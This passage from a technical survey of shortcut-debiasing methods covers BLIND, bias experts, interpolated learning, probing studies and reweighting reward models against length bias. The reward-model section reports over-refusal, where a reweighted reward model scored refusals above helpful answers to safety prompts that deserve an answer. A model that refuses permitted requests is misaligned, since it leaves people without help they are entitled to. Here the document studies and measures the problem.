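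Its bias detector is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal representation of an input and predicts whether the main model will classify that input correctly. It never sees the task's labels, only the record of success and failure. If $s$ is the actual outcome (success or failure) and $d_s(x)$ the probability that the detector gave to it, the main model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{BLIND} = -\big(1-d_s(x)\big)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

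Orgad and Belinkov reason that if a detector can predict whether the main model will succeed without information about the task, the main model must be relying on something simple. The detector and main model train together, as in the original debiased focal loss (DFL). In a second version, the detector predicts the person's demographic group, and the loss gives less weight to examples whose representation reveals that group.

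They tested both versions on classifying the sentiment of 100,000 tweets and predicting occupations from about 400,000 biographies. The tweets' dialect (African American or mainstream US English) stood in for race, and the biographies were labelled by gender. The table shows results for BERT, averaged over five runs. The gap is calculated by taking the difference between the two groups in the model's accuracy on each label's examples, then combining these differences across labels as a root mean square. Sufficiency measures how much the meaning of a prediction differs between groups. Zero is ideal for both measures.

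| Training | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, gap | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gap | Biographies, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9% | 0.267 | 86.4% | 0.136 | 1.559 |
| DFL, demographic detector | 76.2% | 0.124 | 83.4% | 0.122 | 0.709 |
| BLIND | 76.1% | 0.240 | 82.6% | 0.137 | 1.097 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.7% | 0.194 | 84.6% | 0.136 | 1.417 |

Demographic labels made a large difference. On tweets, DFL with labels halved the gap, while BLIND, without them, reduced it by a tenth with almost the same loss of accuracy. On biographies, BLIND left the gap unchanged but improved sufficiency by 30%, compared with 55% for DFL with labels. Just Train Twice did better than BLIND on tweets but worse on biographies.

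It is doubtful that BLIND's success detector finds shortcuts as such. It was 76% accurate on tweets and 85% on biographies. The main model was right on 76.1% of the test tweets and 82.6% of the test biographies, so a detector that always predicted success would have scored about as well, provided the figures come from comparable data. Orgad and Belinkov also point to the detector's good calibration, but a detector that predicted the average success rate for every example would be well calibrated too. In their analysis of the discounts, the detector gave the true outcome a probability above 0.5 on 94% of the tweets that the main model got right and 22% of those it got wrong. BLIND thus mostly discounts whatever the main model already gets right, much as ordinary focal loss does.

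Orgad and Belinkov tested whether the benefit came from accidental regularization by training a detector on random labels. The resulting models did not differ significantly from ordinary ones, which rules out noise as the explanation. However, a detector trained on random labels also gives nearly uniform weights, so ordinary focal loss, which is not among their baselines, would have been a more informative comparison.

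In BERT's representations, information about gender and dialect became harder to extract as $\gamma$ grew, even with BLIND, so the discount affects features that nobody named. In *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024) report a different method that compares well with earlier methods that use no demographic labels.

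### Bias experts

A weak learner should be confident on biased examples and unsure on counter-bias ones. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, found that ordinary training on several labels at once works against this. On MNLI and FEVER, they compared a model trained on all three labels with models trained on yes-or-no questions such as "entailment or not?". The three-label model gained confidence more slowly on biased examples. On counter-bias examples, its confidence started to rise earlier and rose further, which means it was also learning the real task.

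Their remedy is one small binary classifier, or bias expert, per label. To make the expert for label $i$ more biased, they weight its training examples by $q$, an ordinary weak learner's confidence in the correct label:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{target},i} &= -\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{y = i} q^{\alpha}\log e_i(x) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rest},i} &= -\frac{1}{N-N_i}\sum_{y \neq i} (1-q)^{\alpha}\log\big(1-e_i(x)\big)
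\end{aligned}
$$

Here $e_i(x)$ is the expert's probability for its own label, and $N_i$ is the number of examples with that label. The entailment expert learns mainly from easy entailed pairs, where word overlap predicts the label, and from difficult pairs with other labels. It is therefore less likely to learn that negation signals contradiction, which is left to another expert. The main model then trains using PoE with the experts' combined outputs, plus the same small cross-entropy term that Sanh and colleagues used. Each table cell gives accuracy on ordinary data and then on the challenge set, averaged over five runs. The two middle rows are the results that Jeon and colleagues list for earlier methods.

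| Method | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / FEVER-Symmetric | QQP / PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.5 / 62.4 | 85.6 / 63.1 | 91.0 / 33.5 |
| Reweight, small-sample learner, annealed | 82.3 / 69.7 | 87.1 / 65.5 | 85.2 / 57.4 |
| PoE and cross-entropy, TinyBERT | 83.3 / 67.9 | 84.8 / 65.7 | 88.0 / 46.4 |
| Bias experts | 82.7 / 72.6 | 85.6 / 68.1 | 86.8 / 58.1 |

Bias experts scored highest on all three challenge sets. The ablation on HANS supports combining the weighting with binary experts. Accuracy was 67.9% with neither, 68.5% with the weighting alone, 70.0% with binary experts alone and 72.6% with both. Much of the gain came from non-entailment examples for lexical overlap, where accuracy rose from 66.0% with TinyBERT to 83.7%, though scores on these examples vary widely between runs.

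The paraphrase result shows the clearest trade-off in the table. Debiasing raised accuracy on PAWS from 33.5% to 58.1% but lowered it on QQP from 91.0% to 86.8%. Whether this is a net gain depends on how often word overlap is misleading in the data the model is used on. If PAWS-like pairs make up a share $r$ of that data and the rest resembles QQP, the debiased model is more accurate overall when $24.6\,r > 4.2\,(1-r)$, or when $r$ is above about 15%. Even then, 58.1% is below the 69% that a model would score on PAWS-QQP by always answering "not a paraphrase". QQP has only two labels, so splitting the task into yes-or-no questions has no effect there, and the margin over the small-sample learner is only 0.7 points.

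Jeon and colleagues warn that debiasing can make a model perform worse on the majority of examples. They note that in applications such as toxicity classification or medical imaging, this could mean more errors for people in the majority group.

### When easy examples are not biased

A weak learner can also classify an example correctly without relying on a bias. A short, plainly worded sentence pair may be easy because the evidence is clear. If the weak learner solves it by comparing the two sentences, the objective discounts the kind of reasoning that the main model should learn.

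Utama and colleagues trained ten copies of their weak learner on different samples and tested each on MNLI development examples that a simple hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. A model using only the same cues as that classifier would score close to zero on these examples. The weak learners scored 48% to 50% on them, and 56% to 59% on the examples that an overlap model gets wrong. They may have used other shortcuts on some of these examples, but they had probably also learned something about inference. Since they give most predictions a probability above 0.9, the main model would get little training signal from about half of the examples on which a known shortcut fails.

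The breakdown of TinyBERT's errors doesn't resolve this objection because it covers only confident mistakes, which naturally show where a heuristic fails. Training discounts the examples that the weak learner gets right, and Sanh and colleagues did not categorize those. Amirkhani and Pilehvar did examine such examples and found that BERT often relied on different words from TinyBERT.

Re-weighting can also give extra weight to mislabelled examples. Sanh and colleagues compared the examples their model got confidently wrong with a published map of training examples. Those errors fell in the "hard-to-learn" region, which contains many labelling mistakes.

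One reply is that easy evidence and sound evidence overlap little. Orgad and Belinkov cite an argument by Gardner and colleagues that in complex language tasks, every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious, because no single word should settle the answer. That argument concerns single features, such as the word "not". A weak learner built from a pretrained network can combine words from both sentences, so the argument does not cover it.

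The method does not have to judge each example correctly. When Liu and colleagues replaced every member of the Waterbirds error set with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 86.7% to 86.0%, which suggests that performance depended on how much weight each group received. A weak learner that wrongly discounts many sound examples can therefore still help, as long as it discounts the biased groups more. Part of the method's success also comes from balancing the labels. Water birds on water follow the shortcut, but the early model often misclassifies them because water birds are rare, and removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%.

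A weak learner also solves some examples legitimately, and the remaining methods limit the harm from discounting them. Annealing and the added cross-entropy term both restore some of the training signal from easy examples, and both recovered in-distribution accuracy. Bias experts make the weak learner worse at the intended task, so it solves fewer examples legitimately.

### The choice hidden in the weak learner

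A bias-only model generally corrects one bias. Weak learners are a partial exception because they pick up several shortcuts at once, which can help on unfamiliar data. Utama and colleagues trained BERT models on MNLI with confidence regularization and tested them on four other NLI datasets, without tuning for any of them. With an overlap model, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on SICK and 1.4 on SciTail but fell by about half a point on RTE and the GLUE diagnostic set. With the weak learner, it rose by 3.0 points on SICK and by 0.4 to 0.5 on the other three. Those three small gains could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the losses seen with the overlap model.

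However, detecting a shortcut does not guarantee correcting it. TinyBERT had clearly learned that negation signals contradiction, but PoE with TinyBERT lowered accuracy on the MNLI mismatched hard set from 76.7% to 75.6% and, for a model trained on SNLI, lowered accuracy on SNLI hard from 81.2% to 78.1%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had improved accuracy on both kinds of hard set with a classifier built for hypothesis cues.

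Researchers must also choose how weak to make the learner, which determines which features the main model stops using. When larger relatives of TinyBERT served as the weak learner, the main BERT model failed on ordinary data. Training bias experts for 2,000 steps gave 83.8% on MNLI and 68.0% on HANS, while training them fully gave 82.7% and 72.6%. Their weighting exponent $\alpha$ also differs by dataset, at 0.2 for MNLI, 0.01 for FEVER and 0.3 for QQP. Jeon and colleagues leave it to future work to tune such settings without leaking information about the bias.

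Just Train Twice depends most on group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time, the extra weight and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, ten points below ordinary training. Labeling 119 validation examples was enough to reach 86.9%, but someone still has to know the shortcut to write the labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this as an open problem.

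Utama and colleagues' criteria for accuracy and confidence don't require such labels, but their target of 60% to 70% accuracy suits MNLI better than a dataset like QQP, where word overlap solves 80% of the examples. BLIND doesn't require them either. Orgad and Belinkov choose the strongest discount that keeps at least 95% of the best accuracy, which limits the loss of accuracy but doesn't measure the reduction in bias. They warn that BLIND could create false confidence, because remaining bias is harder to discover without demographic data, and encourage users to collect a small validation set with demographic labels.

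## Later tests: representations, wider test sets and reward models, 2021 to 2026

A challenge set measures only a model's answers. A model can score higher on one because it no longer encodes the shortcut, or because it still encodes the shortcut but relies on it less. From 2021, researchers examined the internal representations of debiased models to distinguish these cases. Later work compared many of the objectives on a wider range of tests, and in 2026 researchers tried re-weighting on reward models, which score a language model's responses during training.

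### Reading the shortcut from a debiased model

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined what debiased models encode by using probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of a text from a trained model's internal representation of it. They froze each BERT model and trained linear probes on the vector that it passes to its final classification layer for each sentence pair. One probe predicted whether the hypothesis contains any of 27 negative words, another whether all its words occur in the premise, and a third whether it is a subsequence of the premise. In each probing dataset, half the examples had the property, so random guessing would be right half the time.

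Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe may reach a high score only after seeing a great many examples. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression:

$$C = \frac{L_{\text{unif}}}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{unif}}$ is the number of bits it takes to transmit the answers without the representation, which is one bit per example when the two answers are equally common. $L_{\text{online}}$ is the number of bits it takes with a probe trained on the representation. The probe trains on a small first portion of the data and predicts the next portion. Transmitting each example's correct answer takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave that answer. The probe then retrains on all the data so far and predicts the following portion, until no data are left. If the property is easy to read from the representation, the probe learns it from few examples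 and the total number of bits is small. A compression of 4 means the answers take a quarter of a bit per example.

The table shows results for models trained on MNLI, averaged over five runs. The DFL and PoE models were trained jointly with their bias-only models. HANS accuracy covers only the non-entailment examples for the matching heuristic.

| Objective | Bias-only model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS |
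|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on MNLI | None | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Cross-entropy | None | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| DFL | Overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| PoE | Overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularization | BERT, small sample | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| DFL | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |
| PoE | TinyBERT | 4.2 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |

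Every debiased model got more HANS examples right than the cross-entropy model, but the shortcut was also easier to extract from its representations. With DFL and overlap features, compression for overlap rose from 3.2 to 4.0 while HANS accuracy rose from 38.9% to 67.4%. Most of the information about overlap was already there before debiasing. The code length was 0.53 bits per example for pretrained BERT, 0.31 after ordinary training on MNLI, and 0.25 with DFL.

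When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the discount by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, compression for both overlap properties increased. The increase also seems fairly specific to the shortcuts. They probed the MNLI models for nine general linguistic properties, such as verb tense and whether the subject is plural, and on average the debiased models differed little from the ordinary one.

The pattern is weaker on other data. On FEVER, training against a claim-only model raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric by about 6 points, but compression for negative words rose only from 2.97 to 3.04 with DFL and 3.00 with PoE, within the variation between runs. On SNLI, confidence regularization and one version of DFL with TinyBERT lowered compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1, respectively, but still improved performance on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated compression with the gain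 on the relevant challenge set across models. Six of the seven correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and the one for negation on MNLI was −0.26. With only six to eight models per correlation, none differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

A model may not use the information that a probe can extract from its representations, and the task itself requires some of that information, such as whether a hypothesis contains "not". Mendelson and Belinkov accept that greater extractability is not necessarily bad. They claim that less biased predictions are poor evidence of less biased representations, and the results support this claim.

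Over-correction may explain part of the increase. A model that uses overlap as evidence against entailment depends on overlap as much as one that uses it as evidence for entailment, so both have to encode it. DFL can produce such a reversal, and a larger $\gamma$ makes it more likely, which fits the rise in compression with $\gamma$. Accuracy on HANS's entailment examples would help to test this explanation, but Mendelson and Belinkov report accuracy only on the non-entailment examples.

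They find the result more worrying for social bias, where an encoded attribute such as gender can be a problem in itself. But in Orgad and Belinkov's experiments with BLIND, gender and dialect became harder to extract as $\gamma$ grew, so discounting examples does not always increase extractability.

### Better features or a better last layer

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether debiasing improves the features that the task needs, which a probe for the shortcut does not show. They trained a model, froze all but the last layer, and replaced that layer with a new linear classifier. They trained this classifier on held-out data with the same number of examples from every group, so the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This procedure is called deep feature reweighting. After the replacement, a debiased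 model should keep its lead over a normally trained one if the debiasing objective improved its features, but lose it if the objective mainly improved how the last layer weighs them.

For text, they used MNLI, split into six groups by label and negation, and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as women or Muslims correlate with toxicity. The table shows BERT's accuracy on its worst group with the original last layer and with the new one.

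| Training | MNLI, original | MNLI, new layer | CivilComments, original | CivilComments, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.5 | 72.6 | 61.0 | 78.8 |
| Groups sampled equally often | 62.0 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 79.3 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 73.5 | 73.3 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

Group DRO led cross-entropy by 6 points on MNLI and 19 on CivilComments with the original last layers. With new last layers, its lead on MNLI fell to 0.7 points, and cross-entropy was slightly ahead on CivilComments. The cross-entropy model had therefore already learned the features it needed, but its last layer gave too much weight to the shortcut. Sampling all groups equally often lowered worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 67.5% to 62.0%. A new last layer raised it to 71.6%, so this failure was also mostly in the last layer.

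Izmailov and colleagues did not test DFL or PoE, and their re-weighting used known groups instead of a bias-only model's predictions. Their conclusion probably carries over in part, since DFL and PoE also change only the training signal, but this is an extrapolation. Replacing the last layer does not work for an unknown shortcut, because balancing the held-out data requires a group label for every example.

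The experiment also shows the limits of better weighting. With a new last layer, BERT's accuracy on its worst MNLI group was still about 73%, nearly 10 points below its average. Closing the rest of the gap would take better features, which none of the tested objectives produced.

The results also do not conflict with those of Mendelson and Belinkov. Izmailov and colleagues measured how well the features predict the labels and how well they predict the shortcut. Ordinary training on MNLI improved both. It raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 37.4% to 73.8% when a balanced last layer predicted the labels, and from 69.9% to 83.6% when the layer instead predicted whether a negation word was present.

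### One comparison across three tasks

Most earlier papers tested a few objectives on the challenge sets that matched their bias-only models. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) trained BERT with ten debiasing methods, one of them new, on MNLI, FEVER and QQP. For each task it measured accuracy on ordinary data, on a challenge set (HANS, FEVER-Symmetric or PAWS) and on stress tests. The stress tests are the same kind of test as the appended phrases He and colleagues used, and target weaknesses other than the main shortcut.

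The table gives averages over the three tasks and five runs, with the MNLI stress tests shown separately in the last column. It leaves out two methods that change the model's representations without re-weighting examples.

| Method | Ordinary data | Challenge sets | Stress tests | MNLI stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.8 | 50.7 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| PoE | 86.5 | 61.0 | 63.1 | 61.9 |
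| Confidence regularization | 87.2 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 62.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.8 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Weak learner (TinyBERT) | 85.9 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| Minimax training | 85.6 | 62.9 | 64.3 | 62.6 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 63.2 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| New last layer | 87.0 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| Interpolated learning | 87.4 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 66.5 |

The seven older methods raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points on the challenge sets but by at most 1.6 points on the stress tests. PoE gained 10.3 points on the challenge sets but nothing on average on the stress tests, where it lost 1.0 point on MNLI and gained 0.4 on FEVER and 0.6 on QQP. The MNLI loss is about one standard deviation, so it is weak evidence of harm. No older method gained more than 0.2 points on the MNLI stress tests. As with DRiFt in 2019, gains on HANS did not bring general robustness.

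The averages also obscure how poorly the methods still identified paraphrases. PoE raised accuracy on PAWS from 33.8% to 51.3%, but even the best method reached only 56.9%, while a model that never answered "paraphrase" would score 69%.

On some data, debiasing lowered ordinary accuracy much more than on these three tasks. Korakakis and colleagues also tested PoE on classifying abusive language in tweets. It raised accuracy on the minority examples, where the shortcut fails, from 35.6% to 53.1%, but lowered average accuracy from 81.3% to 69.5%. On CivilComments, it raised accuracy on the minority examples by 6.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points.

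For a wider check, they trained models on GLUE-X, a benchmark that tests a model on other datasets for the same task. GLUE-X has no shortcut labels, so they included only methods that do not need them. Average accuracy was 69.3% with cross-entropy, 69.5% with the weak learner and 69.9% with minimax training. In 2020, Liu and colleagues likewise found no gain from Reweight or PoE on general NLI datasets.

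### Interpolated learning

The method that Korakakis and colleagues propose changes the representations of biased examples instead of their weights. It has four steps:

1. Train TinyBERT on the task. Call the training examples it gets right the majority and those it gets wrong the minority.
2. For each majority example $x_i$ in a batch, pick a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label.
3. Mix the vectors that the main model's encoder $f$ produces for the two examples.
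4. Train the main model on the mixed vector with the original label. Minority examples stay as they are.

The mixture is

$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\,f(x_j), \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,\,0.5)$$

Suppose $x_i$ pairs the premise "The woman is asleep" with the hypothesis "The woman is not sleeping", and $x_j$ is a contradiction without a negation. Mixing their vectors preserves features that both examples share, such as those of a contradiction between two statements. Features present only in $x_i$, such as those for "not", shrink by a quarter on average. Since $\lambda$ never exceeds one half, $x_i$ always makes up at least half of the mixture. Each example's loss keeps its full weight, so the method avoids the reduction in training signal that lowers ordinary accuracy under PoE and DFL.

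Interpolated learning had the highest average on both the challenge sets and the stress tests, about 4 points above group DRO on each. It lost only 0.4 points on ordinary data. It reached 75.6% on HANS, compared with 62.4% for cross-entropy, and raised the average on GLUE-X to 72.4%.

Mixing representations helps even when examples are paired without regard to the shortcut. Mixup, an older technique that mixes random pairs of examples and their labels, scored 69.3% on HANS, achieving about half of the total gain. The remaining 6 points came from how interpolated learning pairs examples and limits the mixture. Accuracy dropped sharply when Korakakis and colleagues drew $\lambda$ from the whole interval between 0 and 1. The choice of auxiliary model made little difference. When the main model identified the minority examples itself, after two epochs of training, the HANS score was still 75.3%.

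They also repeated the probing experiment on MNLI. Compression for overlap was 2.9 with cross-entropy, 3.9 with PoE and 4.5 with confidence regularization, which agrees with Mendelson and Belinkov's findings. It was 2.7 with interpolated learning, but the difference from cross-entropy is within the variation between runs, so there is little evidence that interpolation removes the shortcut. Interpolated learning did achieve the best HANS score without increasing compression, so a model can resist a shortcut without encoding it more clearly.

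Korakakis and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves for a paper that proposes a competing method. One of the baselines, minimax training, is earlier work by two of the three researchers. DFL is not among the baselines. The PoE baseline does not look unusually weak, since its 7-point gain on HANS is within the range of earlier results. In the probing results, the figures for PoE and Just Train Twice are identical in all six measurements and their standard deviations, which may be a copying error.

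In a test with label noise, changing 5% of the training labels cut accuracy with cross-entropy from 84.9% to 41.8% on MNLI and from 85.2% to 44.3% on CivilComments, while interpolated learning scored 64.8% and 62.8%. Such large drops are hard to explain with so little noise. Izmailov and colleagues count 89% of the training comments in CivilComments as not toxic, so a model that always answered "not toxic" would score far higher than any of these models. The noise test is therefore poor evidence that interpolated learning is more robust than the other methods.

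### Reward models that prefer longer answers

Developers often train language models with human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then trains to produce responses that score well. If $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, the usual loss for a pair is

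$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Length is a shortcut for reward models, as negation is for MNLI models. In open preference datasets, the preferred response is the longer one 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong link between length and reward. A language model can then raise its reward just by writing more.

In 2023, researchers used a product of experts to counter length bias in reward models. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) instead re-weights the training pairs, without a bias-only model. It uses a benchmark to define the shortcut and weights each pair according to its estimated effect on that benchmark.

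The benchmark, RM-Bench, covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each response exists in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct response has the richer style on the Easy split, the two styles match on Normal, and the wrong response has the richer style on Hard. Random guessing would score 50% on each split. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model in the ordinary way from Google's Gemma 2 9B, and it scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard.

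Their procedure, called patterning, has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on the unweighted pairs.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of it by adding noise while continuing to train, so that all of them still fit the data well.
3. For each training pair and each benchmark split, measure how the two losses vary together across these versions.
4. Choose a target, the desired change in the loss on each split, and compute the weights that should produce it.
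5. Train a new reward model from the start with these weights.

The third step gives a susceptibility for every split $i$ and training pair $j$:

$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. Suppose the versions that do better than average on a certain pair also tend to do better on Hard. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, which means that giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on Hard. If $d\mu$ is the target, the weights are

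$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\big)_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ finds the smallest set of changes to the weights that should produce the target. Some weights come out negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swap the preferred and rejected responses and use the size of the weight.

They tried two targets. The simpler one has three numbers, which specify a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. The finer one has fifteen, one for each split in each of five domains, where safety prompts that a model should refuse and those it should answer are counted as separate domains. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs on 74,508 training pairs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark and is not part of either target.

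| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-number target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-number target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points with the simpler target and 10.2 with the finer one. But with the simpler target, accuracy fell by 14.0 points on Easy and 1.5 on Normal, where style gives no help. So the model relied less on style but did not judge content any better. DFL had a similar trade-off on HANS. The finer target gave a better balance, with a loss of only 5.6 points on Easy.

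The gains also varied by domain. With the simpler target, accuracy on Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9% for chat but only from 29.1% to 29.4% for code.

The simpler target seriously worsened over-refusal, the tendency to refuse requests that a model should answer. On safety prompts that deserve an answer, the reward model often scored a refusal above a helpful response, and its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy and from 92.2% to 75.4% on Normal.

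Each training pair has its own weight, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in individual pairs. They found 2,112 pairs in which people had rejected a refusal in favor of a response at least twice as long. Training on these pairs helps a reward model learn not to reward needless refusals, but the pairs also look like examples of length bias. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% had negative weights, so the new model trained on the reverse of people's preference for those pairs. Setting all 2,112 weights to 1 reduced the loss on Easy from 44.1 points to 13.3 and slightly increased the overall gain on Hard, to 14.6 points.

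Here length was a shortcut in most of the data but a by-product of the right answer in some of it, and a broad correction removed its effect in both cases. The finer target avoided most of the damage by treating these prompts as a separate domain. Accuracy on their Easy split fell by only 1.7 points, but the loss on RewardBench 2 tripled, from 1.4 to 4.3 points.

The weights do more than penalise length. Their correlation with the difference in word count between the two responses is only −0.23 for the simpler target. Re-weighting by length alone overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and lowered performance on RewardBench 2 much more than these weights did.

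Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to score the result, so the gain on Hard is less surprising than a gain on an independent test would be. RewardBench 2 is not fully independent either, because they consulted it when they chose the targets and the strength. Learned-Mixin +H and other objectives whose settings were chosen on the challenge set have the same problem. The theory behind the weights holds only for small changes, and these changes were large, with 5% of the pairs reversed under the simpler target and 18% under the finer one. Wang and colleagues say that it is an empirical finding that the weights still work at this strength.

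Their closest comparison is SteerRM, which suppresses internal features related to formatting and needs no retraining. Its best gain on Hard was 10.3 points, or 13.2 when it used examples from RM-Bench to find the features, though these gains were on different reward models. Patterning requires much more compute. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each target needs another training run.

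### Larger models

Most of the evidence on re-weighting comes from BERT-base. Larger and better-pretrained models depend less on the NLI shortcuts, even without debiasing. Izmailov and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on MNLI was 66.1% for BERT-base and 81.2% for DeBERTa-large. None of the objectives they tested improved BERT's accuracy by as much.

Korakakis and colleagues also found that larger models were more accurate on the challenge sets. With cross-entropy training, accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% for BERT-base to 73.8% for BERT-large and 78.9% for T5-3B, which has three billion parameters. On PAWS, it rose from 33.8% to 42.9% and 51.2%. Interpolated learning raised T5-3B's accuracy further, to 84.5% on HANS and 65.1% on PAWS. They did not train the larger models with PoE or the other older methods, so the comparison does not show how much those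 methods would still add.

Increasing model size helped much less against the length shortcut in reward models. After ordinary training, the versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 41.5%, 42.4% and 44.3% on RM-Bench Hard. One likely reason is that a better grasp of language helps a model recognize that two sentences with the same words can differ in meaning, but does not let it determine whether people preferred a response for its length or its content.

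With the simpler target, the weights that Wang and colleagues computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for the smaller model in the same family and 13.6 points for the larger one. On Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. A developer could therefore compute the weights on a small model and use them to train a larger one in the same family.

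All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and those tested on NLI were first trained on the biased data. The results therefore do not establish how much the large language models of 2025 and 2026 rely on word overlap or hypothesis cues when prompted with NLI questions.
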